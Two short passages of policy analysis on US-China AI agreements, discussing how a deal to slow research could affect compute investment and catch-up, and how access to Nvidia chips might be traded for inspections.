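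An agreement may not last even if nobody cheats. A deal to slow down research could leave China free to keep building data centres, and so able to move much faster if the deal collapsed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models verified restraint between countries, acknowledges that restraint can change how much each side invests in computing power, which can in turn change how quickly the follower catches up during a treaty. Its calculations hold the growth of computing power fixed, so they don't show how large the effect would be.

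The two approaches conflict over Nvidia's newest chips, which strategic denial is meant to withhold but which Washington may need to offer in a negotiation. Access to American chips is useful in a negotiation only while China wants them and can't make enough of its own. Beijing has already restricted purchases of some H200s that Washington had licensed, so it is unlikely to accept inspectors in return for that chip. It might accept inspectors in return for the newest ones. If Washington waits until Huawei can supply Chinese developers, it will have little left to offer except limits on its own AI.
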